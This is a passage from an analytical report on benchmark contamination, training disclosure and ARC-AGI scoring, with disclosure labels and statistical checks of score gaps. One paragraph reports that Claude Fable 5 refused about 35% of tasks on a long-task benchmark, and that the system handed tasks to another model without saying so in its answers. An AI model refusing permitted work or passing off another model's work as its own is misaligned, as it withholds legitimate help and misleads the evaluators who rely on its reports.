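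By this standard, OpenAI was free to train o3 on 300 ARC puzzles but had to tell the public clearly that it had done so. People can apply the standard without guessing whether the company meant to target ARC, and without the access to a model that equal tuning requires. Every other company has the same duty, including those whose models appeared beside o3 without a note about their training.

The obvious weakness of this view is that disclosing an advantage doesn't remove it. A reader who learns that one model trained on the public split and another didn't still has to work out how many points that training added.

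### The survey of 30 developers

Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer reporting results on a public test set should release the model's training data or publish its train-test overlap. To find out how many did, they examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024.

They scored each developer one or zero. A developer got a one if its training data was public, because anyone could then measure the overlap. Otherwise, to get a one, it had to report the overlap in meaningful detail for the public benchmarks on which it gave scores, and describe its method clearly. A developer that had removed test items before training could count that as zero overlap.

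Nine of the 30 developers passed, three only after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and the BigCode project had released their training data, while OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer had published accounts of their checks. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic because it had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard was fairly low, since Zhang and colleagues didn't judge whether the methods were good.

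They compare reporting overlap to publishing a confidence interval, the range around an estimate that shows how uncertain it is. The comparison is a good argument that whoever publishes a number should also publish what readers need to interpret it. But a confidence interval is much easier to use. For o3's 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, it would be about eight points either way, whereas readers can't work out from an overlap of 1% how many points to take off a score.

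The measure also covers only test items. A developer could search its training data for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, find none, and pass without disclosing that it had trained on the benchmark's training split. OpenAI disclosed such training for GPT-4, but it would have passed without doing so.

When a test is hidden, neither the model's developer nor the test's owner can calculate the overlap alone. OpenAI had o3's training data but, as far as anyone knows, not the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize had the tasks but not the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite the accusations against o3 as an example of the distrust that grows when companies don't report overlap. An overlap figure wouldn't have settled that dispute, because most critics were complaining about the public training tasks. Zhang and colleagues do suggest that the idea could extend to similar types of task. They also say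 that overlap isn't necessarily bad, which is partly why they avoid the word "contamination".

### The Benchmark Transparency Card

Xu and colleagues found signs that about half of 31 open models had trained on benchmark data. They then designed a 19-field form, the Benchmark Transparency Card, that does cover training splits. They want developers to publish it with every model, even if the rest of the training data stays secret.

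| Part of the card | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Basic model details | Name and version; who made the model and for whom; release date; period covered by the training data; main intended use; other comments |
| Benchmark utilization statement, one for each benchmark | Name and version of the benchmark; whether the model trained on its training, validation or test set, with the number of samples and how the data was organised; any rewording, reformatting or other processing of the data, with its likely effect on the score; whether the developer used the benchmark to tune hyperparameters, and which split |
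| Benchmark evaluation details | All benchmarks used; their versions and any changes to them; detailed scores; any optimisation for particular benchmarks; special steps taken to get the best results; cross-validation results; how well the model's learning transfers between benchmarks; scoring methods; whether code, models and other resources are public |

A validation set consists of tasks that developers set aside to check progress during training. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose themselves, such as how much a model changes at each step of training. Cross-validation means repeating training and testing with the data divided differently each time.

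The middle part is the most relevant to this dispute. If OpenAI had filled it in for o3, readers would have had the name of the split and the number of tasks directly from OpenAI. The hyperparameter field covers a less visible kind of preparation, in which a developer never trains on the benchmark but keeps the settings that score best on it.

The card still leaves out several things that people wanted to know about o3. It has no field for the stage of training, though a developer could mention it when describing how it used the data. The processing field covers puzzles made by altering the benchmark's own tasks, but a developer that invented many similar tasks from scratch could reasonably leave it blank. The card also has no field for the score of a version of the model that hadn't trained on the benchmark.

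### Newer proposals

*Benchmark Contamination* proposes a shorter form to accompany each score. Its four fields cover results for subgroups of the test, the harness and number of attempts, controls against contamination, and whether the benchmark's makers have published a way to generate fresh items. The person reporting the score marks each of five kinds of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.

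"Unknown" is a valid answer if it comes with a reason: nobody in the reporter's position could know, nobody checked, or the company knows and won't tell. A blank space on a chart can mean any of these very different things. In December 2024, ARC Prize could have used the form to mark o1-preview's exposure to ARC as unknown, which would have been more accurate than showing the model with no note.

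Training on a public split while the test stays hidden fits best under the form's "distributional" kind, in which the items are new but the pattern is familiar. To mark this kind as controlled, a reporter must change the test items in ways that shouldn't matter, such as renaming people in a word problem, and publish the scores on both versions. For ARC, this would mean recolouring the grids. But the form has no field for the splits a developer trained on, so a company could write "not controlled" without saying which splits it used.

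The paper compares its own form with a card by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, which has a category for training data that shares a benchmark's task format or reasoning pattern. Developers could record lookalike tasks there. However, the card describes a benchmark at the time of the benchmark's release, so it can't record how a particular model was trained years later.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) doubt that more documentation forms will help, because developers have seldom filled in earlier ones. Their system automatically collects what companies and testers have published about 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For the median benchmark, it could fill only 10.7% of the documentation fields. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or a sampling setting. Automatic collection saves work, but it can't recover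 facts about training that a company never published.

*Gaperon* (2025) comes closest to full disclosure. It describes a suite of French and English language models whose developers deliberately trained some versions on benchmarks and named them accordingly. They trained a version called Young on 400 billion tokens of a mixture called White Pepper, which included benchmark training sets, and then on another 100 billion tokens of a mixture called Garlic, which included the test sets.

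Readers therefore know which splits went into training, when, and how large the mixture was. They can also compare the later versions with Young, which nobody could do for o3. The comparison is imperfect because the Pepper version also trained on a lot of other text that Young hadn't seen.

### What companies disclose about exposure

The large companies publish much less about their training splits. *Benchmark Contamination* reports an audit of 38 documents, including 12 system cards, which companies publish alongside a model to describe its testing and safety. Two outside coders looked at the first capability score in each document. For that score, none of the 12 system cards mentioned any control against test items in the training data.

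The audit considered only one score per document, so a company could have discussed contamination elsewhere. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter of the model's system card, the company examined three benchmarks closely for contamination and omitted its results on MMMU-Pro because it couldn't resolve its concerns.

Another page on the same site, *Benchmark Contamination* (unrelated to the paper of that name), describes how Anthropic filtered its training data, including by matching images, and notes that some leakage is inevitable. For SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, Claude compared each proposed fix with the official one and rated how likely the model was to have memorised it. The results held up wherever Anthropic set the threshold for discarding suspicious fixes. These checks are thorough,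 but they are meant to find leaked test answers, and a reader couldn't learn from them whether Anthropic had trained on a public split.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also acknowledged concerns that exposure to old flaws had affected such results, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws, dated June to August 2026, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. The fall from 100% doesn't measure the effect of exposure, because OpenAI says some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. But readers can see both scores and why OpenAI built the second test.

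OpenAI can also describe how a test relates to training. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publishing the card it clarified which of its alignment tests (checks of whether the model behaves as intended) it had built after training, and how one of them related to the training itself. The company's launch announcement has no comparable statement about ARC-AGI-3.

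Academic developers often give more detail. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe 1,535 synthetic tasks they made to train a model to use a computer's command line. They compared every training task with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, about five million pairs in all.

Zou and colleagues first looked for shared runs of 13 or 14 words or symbols and found none. They then used looser measures of similarity to pick out 190 suspicious pairs of tasks and had GPT-5.6 Luna compare the tasks in each pair. It classified none as a copy or close paraphrase. They publish the methods, the thresholds and a table of results for each benchmark, so another team could repeat the check.

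Even this careful report doesn't answer every question about preparation. The comparison covers the 1,535 new tasks and the test items, but not public training splits or the data on which Alibaba had already trained the underlying Qwen model. The most important fact about the model's preparation is that the new tasks are the same general kind of work as those in Terminal-Bench, on which its score rose by 14.2% after training. Zou and colleagues are open about this, and the improvement may well be useful to anyone who wants a command-line assistant, but a reader who saw only "no contamination found" would not learn about the similarity.

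### What ARC Prize requires

ARC Prize has detailed rules on how it tests models and reports the results, but very few on what companies must disclose about training. As of November 2026, its policy doesn't require anyone to disclose that they trained a model on public ARC tasks. Someone who publishes an unverified score should state which data they tested on and how they tested, but the policy doesn't mention the data they trained on.

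The rules on test conditions are much stricter. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and the settings for each model, and promises to declare any use of tools. If it omits a score for one of a model's reasoning levels, it explains why. It also discloses donations from AI companies, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it.

ARC Prize explained this approach when it announced ARC Prize Verified, its programme for certifying scores. It said that readers can't fairly compare the scores companies report themselves, because companies choose different data, prompts and much else. A company may display the programme's badge only beside a score that ARC Prize has verified on hidden tasks. Outside academics review the process. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had asked in 2024 how o3 would do without its ARC training. The badge certifies a model's score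 but doesn't show how the model would do without such training.

The penalties for "targeting our evaluation sets" are severe for a rule that the policy barely defines, and can include a ban from future testing. The board makes a recommendation after consulting the academics, and ARC Prize may publicly note that it invalidated the results.

"Evaluation sets" probably means the hidden tasks, since ARC Prize lets anyone use the public ones. But ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also have a public set called the evaluation set, so the phrase is not entirely clear. It is also unclear whether training on a million imitations of the public games counts as targeting the hidden ones under the policy. ARC Prize could fix both problems by defining its terms and asking each company how it trained its model. If it doesn't ask, it may never have reason to investigate a company that says nothing about its training.

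### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A disagreement over test conditions in September 2026 led ARC Prize to label its charts more fully. ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The first, the standard harness, gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The second, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

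ARC Prize published the scores for every reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 37 points higher with the adapter than with the standard harness. Even with reasoning switched off, it did far better with the adapter than with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best standard run.

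In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness. Opus 5's almost certainly did too, because ARC Prize began reporting adapter scores on its leaderboard only after testing Astra.

Other publications repeated the row without the explanation. The software company Vellum compared Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% and suggested that the 98.6% in another article came from a different harness. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is Astra's adapter score at maximum reasoning. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

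With the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still about twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's, so the fair comparison would also have impressed readers. The Next Web also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A harness made by another company isn't the same as general API settings, but the result suggests that 30.2% is not the limit of what Opus 5 can do.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels each one, and it regards them as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

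These labels describe the test, not the training. If Astra had practised on a million imitation games before both runs, both labels would still be accurate. A reader who sees "standard harness" may assume the whole comparison is fair, when only the test conditions were the same.

The Astra case still suggests how to label training. Publishing both scores let readers see how much the harness mattered, but they couldn't tell from the word "tuned" on the o3 chart how much the ARC training had mattered. ARC Prize could produce both of Astra's scores because it ran the tests itself. Measuring the effect of training requires a second model, which usually only the developer can supply. The press coverage also shows that a qualification in a footnote doesn't reach readers, so it should be in the name of the row or bar. Every model in the comparison needs its own qualification, because readers couldn't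 tell from a note on Astra's score how Opus 5 had been tested.

### A fuller label for o3

The label below is original to this report, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI has proposed it. It includes questions from the forms above and some that those forms leave out. The answers come from what OpenAI and ARC Prize had made public by the end of December 2024.

| Question | Answer for o3 |
|---|---|
| Which split did the model train on? | ARC-AGI-1 public training set, according to OpenAI |
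| How much of it? | 300 of 400 tasks; number of attempts at each task not disclosed |
| At what stage of training? | Not disclosed; OpenAI's Rythm Garg ruled out extra fine-tuning of the final model for ARC |
| Did the developer use lookalike tasks? | Apparently not, according to Chollet; no statement from OpenAI |
| Did anyone test a version without this exposure? | No |
| What exposure did the comparison models have? | Unknown |
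| Who checked these answers? | Nobody outside OpenAI |

A chart can't fit all this, but its labels can be longer than one word. The o3 bar could read "o3, trained on 300 public ARC tasks; no untrained version tested". The bars for the older models could read "ARC exposure unknown", and the chart could link to the full table.

Readers would have learned more from this table than from the word "tuned". Commentators disagreed about the stage of training, but the table would have shown that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. The task count would have made people less likely to misreport "75% of the training set" as "75% of the dataset". And nobody could have taken o1's unmarked bar as evidence that o1 had never seen an ARC puzzle.

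The number of attempts matters as much as the number of tasks. "Trained on 300 tasks" could describe a model that read 300 puzzles once during pretraining, which is very little practice, or one that attempted each puzzle 10,000 times in reinforcement learning, for a total of three million graded attempts. For lookalike tasks, a useful disclosure would likewise give the number of tasks and explain how closely the developer modelled them on the benchmark.

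The most valuable entry would be the score of a version not trained on the split, because it would show roughly how many points that training had added. It is also the hardest entry to obtain. A developer without such a version can reasonably write "not tested", so that readers don't assume the effect was small.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC, so its label would be quite different. With both labels on one chart, readers could have seen that training data was one of the differences between the two models.

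### Secrets, costs and unchecked answers

Companies often treat their training data as a trade secret, and some of the answers, such as how a company makes millions of practice tasks and when it uses them, could reveal valuable methods to competitors. But the number of public ARC tasks in o3's training revealed very little, and OpenAI was willing to share it. A company can also mark one answer as withheld and still give the others. If most companies withheld everything, readers would at least know that information was missing.

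Secrecy is also unfair to companies that are open. OpenAI disclosed the 300 puzzles and was accused of cheating, while nobody asked whether the companies that had disclosed nothing had cheated too. *Benchmark Contamination* makes the related point that demanding certainty penalises those who report candidly. Marking every other model's exposure as "unknown" would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

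The effort required is a weaker objection for most of the label. When a developer deliberately adds a training split, someone has assembled the data and can count the tasks. Accidental copies take more work to find, but small teams manage it. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model trained on a single graphics processor, searched the training data for overlap with six benchmarks, removed 23 examples, and published the search thresholds. It says this doesn't prove the data is free of contamination.

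Outsiders can also do some of the checking cheaply. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes three experiments that used public tools and modest spending on API access, and argues that model providers should disclose exposure when it materially affects scores. Searching a frontier company's training data would cost more than searching a hobby project's, because there is far more of it, but it would still cost little compared with training the model. Labeling a score doesn't require a new training run, though producing a version of the model that wasn't trained on the split can.

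Lack of motivation seems to be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than cost. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks, tools and scripts to calculate overlap. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, and the researchers blame a lack of incentives to be transparent. A company has little reason to publish facts that might make its score look less impressive unless its competitors must do the same.

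The hardest problem is that outsiders usually can't check the answers. A company could report 300 tasks when it had used 3,000, or deny using lookalikes that it had generated under another name. The paper *Benchmark Contamination* concedes that its form makes a missing claim conspicuous but can't prevent a false one. It also warns that companies might fill in the form without doing the checks. The program released with the form catches some weak answers, such as a claim that the model couldn't look up answers during the test when nobody monitored whether it stayed inside the test environment, but it can't detect a false answer that is plausible.

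A specific statement is still more useful than silence, because someone may later find evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI had reported a strong result on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems he or she tried and none of a set of recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample, and the recent ones may have been harder, but the critic could test OpenAI's claim because it was specific.

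ARC Prize could also ask companies about their training data before it agrees to test their models. It already requires them to promise not to retain the semi-private tasks, although it can't inspect their computers to check. A promise about training data would be no easier to verify, but a company that lied would be breaking an agreement with ARC Prize as well as misleading the public.

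## What a hidden test set does and does not show

A hidden test set measures how well a model solves puzzles it hasn't seen, whatever the company discloses about its training data. Defenders of o3 often argue that its 75.7% score on the semi-private tasks shows it wasn't reproducing memorised ARC answers. They are right, unless those tasks had leaked. But most critics instead accuse OpenAI of training o3 on this kind of puzzle. The score doesn't rule that out, because such training, if it works, also improves performance on new puzzles.

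The ARC competitions are the clearest evidence that a high hidden-set score doesn't disprove targeting. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored over 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set in that year's contest, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The teams were openly trying to beat ARC, yet a leak is very unlikely because the winning programs can run offline and ARC Prize keeps the private set away from outside companies.

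Anthropic's Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record to 30.2% in July 2026. The Decoder noted that Anthropic hadn't explained the improvement, and called targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible factors. That was a guess, but readers couldn't rule it out from the score on hidden games.

How much practice helps depends on how the makers choose the hidden tasks. Suppose they write 1,000 puzzles, shuffle them and hide 200. The hidden and public puzzles then come from the same distribution and differ only by chance. This makes the hidden score a fair estimate of how the model would do on more puzzles of the same kind, but it also makes practice on the public puzzles as useful as possible. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper therefore advises benchmark designers to make hidden tasks differ from anything public. However, this makes a lower score on the hidden tasks harder to interpret, because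 the model may have overfitted to the public tasks or the hidden ones may be harder.

### The gap between o3's scores

People often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on public and hidden tasks. In its smaller run, o3 scored 7.1 points higher on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private set. In the larger run, the gap was 4.0 points. Luck could account for some of this, because one set may happen to contain more puzzles that suit the model. The usual formula for the size of such chance differences is:

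Standard error of the gap = √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m )

Here p is the score on the n public tasks, and q is the score on the m semi-private tasks.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation score, 400 tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Semi-private score, 100 tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Gap | 7.1 points | 4.0 points |
| p(1 − p)/n | 0.828 × 0.172 / 400 = 0.000356 | 0.915 × 0.085 / 400 = 0.000194 |
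| q(1 − q)/m | 0.757 × 0.243 / 100 = 0.001840 | 0.875 × 0.125 / 100 = 0.001094 |
| Standard error | √0.002196, or 4.7 points | √0.001288, or 3.6 points |
| Approximate 95% range for the gap | −2 to 16 points | −3 to 11 points |

Both ranges include zero, so the scores are compatible with no real gap, but they are also compatible with a gap of ten points. The second run adds little independent evidence because the same model attempted the same puzzles.

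Most of the uncertainty comes from the small semi-private set. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error for the smaller run would have been about 2.9 points. The formula probably overstates the error slightly, because a score of 75.7% on 100 tasks implies that o3 got partial credit on some of them, and partial credit makes scores vary a little less.

### What an exact gap would measure

Even if each set had a million tasks, the gap would not show how much the training split had helped o3. A simple model of the two scores shows why:

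- Public evaluation score = a + t + e + m
- Semi-private score = a + t + h
- Gap = e + m − h

In this model, a is what o3 would have scored on the semi-private tasks with no ARC training, and t is the points it gained from the 300 training puzzles. The public evaluation tasks may be easier, which would add e points to the public score. If o3 had seen those tasks in training, that would add another m points. Any leak of the semi-private tasks would add h points to the semi-private score.

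Both scores include the benefit of the training split, t, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The gap would have been 7.1 whether the 300 puzzles had added 20 points to both scores or nothing to either. This is only approximate, because practice could help slightly more on one set than the other, but there's no reason to expect a large difference. The gap is useful mainly for detecting leaks of the public evaluation tasks, which OpenAI was not known to have used.

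The gap between public and semi-private scores is hard to interpret even as evidence of leaked answers. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones, so a model that had seen no answers should still score higher on the public set. ARC Prize also treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are leaking. A small gap could therefore mean that neither set had leaked or that both had.

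A gap can also narrow because scores approach 100%. The gap for o3 shrank from 7.1 to 4.0 points when it took more samples. Chance could explain the change, but o3 already solved 83% of the public tasks, so it had less room to improve on them than on the semi-private ones.

### How ARC Prize protects the hidden tasks

ARC Prize relies mainly on preventing leaks. It requires every company whose model it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means keeping no copy of the puzzles after the test. It doesn't give models web search, since a search query could reveal a puzzle. It also tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback, which would let them tune a model to the hidden set without seeing it.

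ARC Prize accepts that some leakage may happen anyway, so it aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. By the time many companies have handled one set of puzzles, the most important scores should come from a newer set.

When outsiders submit a system for verification, ARC Prize also checks that its scores on the public and semi-private sets agree. The gap it allows is different for each benchmark.

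| Benchmark | Set on which ARC Prize expects the higher score | Largest gap it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither; similar difficulty | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

These limits don't apply to companies' models, but o3 would have met the first one in both runs. Ten points is a sensible limit because it is about twice the standard error for a system with o3's scores.

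The three-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict. Each set has 120 tasks, so if a system solves about half of them, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is about 6.5 points. A system equally good at both sets would then exceed the limit about two times in three. ARC Prize calibrated the difficulty of the two sets carefully, which should reduce the variation somewhat, and the limit is easier to meet when scores are close to 0% or 100%. But the limit would still reject some honest entries by chance.

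These limits barely affect a developer who trains on lookalike tasks. If the lookalikes resemble both sets equally, training on them raises both scores and the gap stays about the same.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder?

ARC Prize contradicts itself about whether the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are easier than the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, its April 2026 paper, calls the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. In its current testing policy, which it revised after testing GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

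Suppose a system scores 80% on the public games and 70% on the semi-private ones. If the public games are easier, you would expect this gap even if the developer had not targeted them. If they are harder, the system has done suspiciously well on the games its developer could study. With the scores reversed, you would have reason to suspect a leak of the hidden games if the paper is right about which set is harder, but not if the policy is right. ARC Prize would accept the system in either case, because the gap is within its 15-point limit, which applies whichever score is higher.

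The best public comparison weakly supports the paper. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games and 7.8% on the 55 semi-private ones. With so few games, the standard error of that 5.5-point gap could be nearly eight points. ARC Prize may have changed its mind after seeing results from stronger models, or the policy may contain a mistake. Until ARC Prize explains the change, the gap on ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence of either overfitting or leakage.

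### Why Claude Fable 5 had no verified score

Under its retention rule, ARC Prize declined in June 2026 to run its verified tests on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. Anthropic required data retention for the model, so testing it would have left copies of the hidden puzzles with the company. ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

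The main danger was to later tests. Fable 5 had already finished training, but puzzles stored at Anthropic could have ended up in another model's training data. ARC Prize chose to protect the set, so readers had no verified score for a leading model.

Unverified scores on public tasks were a poor substitute. That summer, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 98.98% with Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 to rerun any game on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The result therefore depended on two models, a purpose-built harness and second attempts, all on games that anyone could study.

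ARC Prize eventually published scores for Fable 5. Its list of model scores, *Results*, shows 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize and Anthropic presumably agreed on acceptable terms, since the policy requires zero retention from every company, but the list doesn't include the terms or the test date. A successor, Fable 5.2, is listed at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 in an entry dated 9 November.

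Fable 5 also caused a different problem on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks. The system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through some of them and recorded the change in a separate log, not in the answer. Even with secret questions, a tester who missed the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

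### Writing new problems to match an old test

If a benchmark has no hidden set, researchers can write one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, whose test questions had been public since 2021. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. (Hugh Zhang, the first author, is not either of the Zhangs who led the studies of train-test overlap and model rankings.)

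People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. The team started with 2,108 problems and threw out any that a second person answered differently. After a further quality check, it chose 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

The new problems closely matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 also scored about the same on both sets.

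The largest drops on the new problems were about 8%. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. The leading models of the time, including those from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, did about equally well on both sets.

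Hugh Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral had cleaned the training data for just one of its models. They think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to do the arithmetic, even if they had seen some of the test questions. Some of the overfitted models could also do the arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

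GPT-4's result is the most useful one for the ARC dispute. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training set, yet the GPT models showed little or no drop on GSM1k. So a model can train on a benchmark's training split and still do about as well on new problems as on the public test. The training may have raised both of GPT-4's scores or neither, and comparing them can't show which.

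Leaked test questions didn't explain all the drops either. One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral trained further on mathematics, showed little sign of having memorised the GSM8K test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected similar training data, or saved several versions of a model and released the one with the best GSM8K score. Choosing a version this way doesn't require putting any benchmark questions into the training data.

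### Whether hidden tests stay useful for longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and didn't find that hidden tests go on separating good models from better ones for longer than public tests do. You might expect such a difference if secrecy prevented most preparation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't stop the best models' scores from bunching together once developers know what a test is like.

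That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks lasted considerably longer on average, a sample that small might easily not show it.

The study also doesn't measure speed, although its hypothesis was that public benchmarks saturate faster. It measures how close together the top five models are at one moment, using this index:

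S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. SE is calculated as it was for o3 above, except that Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

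That choice can change a benchmark's category. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-task benchmark and the fifth scores 85%. With the square root, S is about 0.8, which counts as high saturation in the study. With the actual number of tasks, S is about 0.01, at the bottom of the "low" category. Akhtar and colleagues tested both versions and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

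The index can be high even when models haven't mastered the test. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the four models on its official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The formula gives an S of about 0.98 for those four, even though none of them could play the games. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and use the term "stagnation" for cases where the best models score close together but far below a benchmark's ceiling.

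A benchmark's age and size were the two best predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. ARC-AGI-1 is both old and small, and ten entries on ARC Prize's list now all score 98.5% on it. The saturation index would be the same whether the companies behind those entries targeted ARC or their models became good enough to solve nearly every puzzle without special preparation.

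### Training the same model twice

Training the same o3 model with and without the 300 puzzles would have given an estimate of t, which cancels out of the public-private gap.

OpenAI could have avoided two complete training runs by taking a checkpoint from before the model saw any ARC puzzles and continuing to train two copies of it. One copy would get the 300 puzzles and the other 300 unrelated problems, so that both received the same amount of training. ARC Prize would then test both copies on the semi-private set with the same prompt and number of samples.

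Using the same tasks for both copies makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the copy trained on ARC solves 76 of the 100 tasks, including 15 that the other copy misses, and the other copy solves 66, including five that the first misses. The difference is ten points, with a standard error of about 4.4, compared with about 6.4 if each copy had taken a different set of 100 tasks. The true benefit could still be anywhere from about one to 19 points, and two training runs can also differ by chance. A convincing experiment would need more hidden tasks and several pairs of copies, which would be expensive for a frontier model but manageable for a smaller one.

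*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design to test whether AI agents learn from experience with office work. The benchmark has 24 groups of ten tasks, in areas such as finance and healthcare. In each group, one copy of an agent can learn from five training tasks before it attempts five held-out tasks, while a second copy attempts the held-out tasks without that experience. The training tasks contain rules invented for a particular company, such as when an invoice expires, and the held-out tasks combine those rules in new ways. Training experience raised scores on the held-out tasks by up to 16.44 percentage points.

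The agents saved what they learned as written skills, and their weights didn't change, so the result is weak evidence of how much o3 gained. Zhou and colleagues also kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after learning from the training tasks, so some gain was almost guaranteed.

Their more useful finding for the ARC dispute is that when agents learned from training questions with the correct answers, they improved on held-out tasks from the same group but sometimes got worse at tasks from other groups. Agents that learned from the scores of their own attempts applied what they had learned to other groups more reliably. A developer who ran the experiment on ARC should therefore also test both copies on unrelated reasoning problems. If training on the ARC puzzles raised those scores too, it would have improved the model's reasoning more broadly. If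 only the ARC score rose, the critics would have a much better case.

The experiment could still mislead people if the developer left out only the official puzzles. If both copies had already trained on a million similar puzzles, another 300 would make almost no difference, and the developer could truthfully report that the training split had added almost nothing to its score. To measure the full effect of preparing for ARC, the developer would also have to leave the similar puzzles out of the second copy's training, and outsiders usually couldn't verify that it had.

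## Whether outsiders can tell what a model was trained on

Outsiders can't read a company's training data, but they can look for traces of it in the model's output. A model usually predicts a text better if that text was in its training data. Xu and colleagues built a test for undeclared training on benchmarks, and also designed the Benchmark Transparency Card, which developers can use to declare how they used benchmarks. In 2024 they applied the test to GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks from which OpenAI had taken training problems for GPT-4.

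### Comparing a benchmark with a reworded copy

The test relies on two measures of how well a model predicts a text. The first is perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

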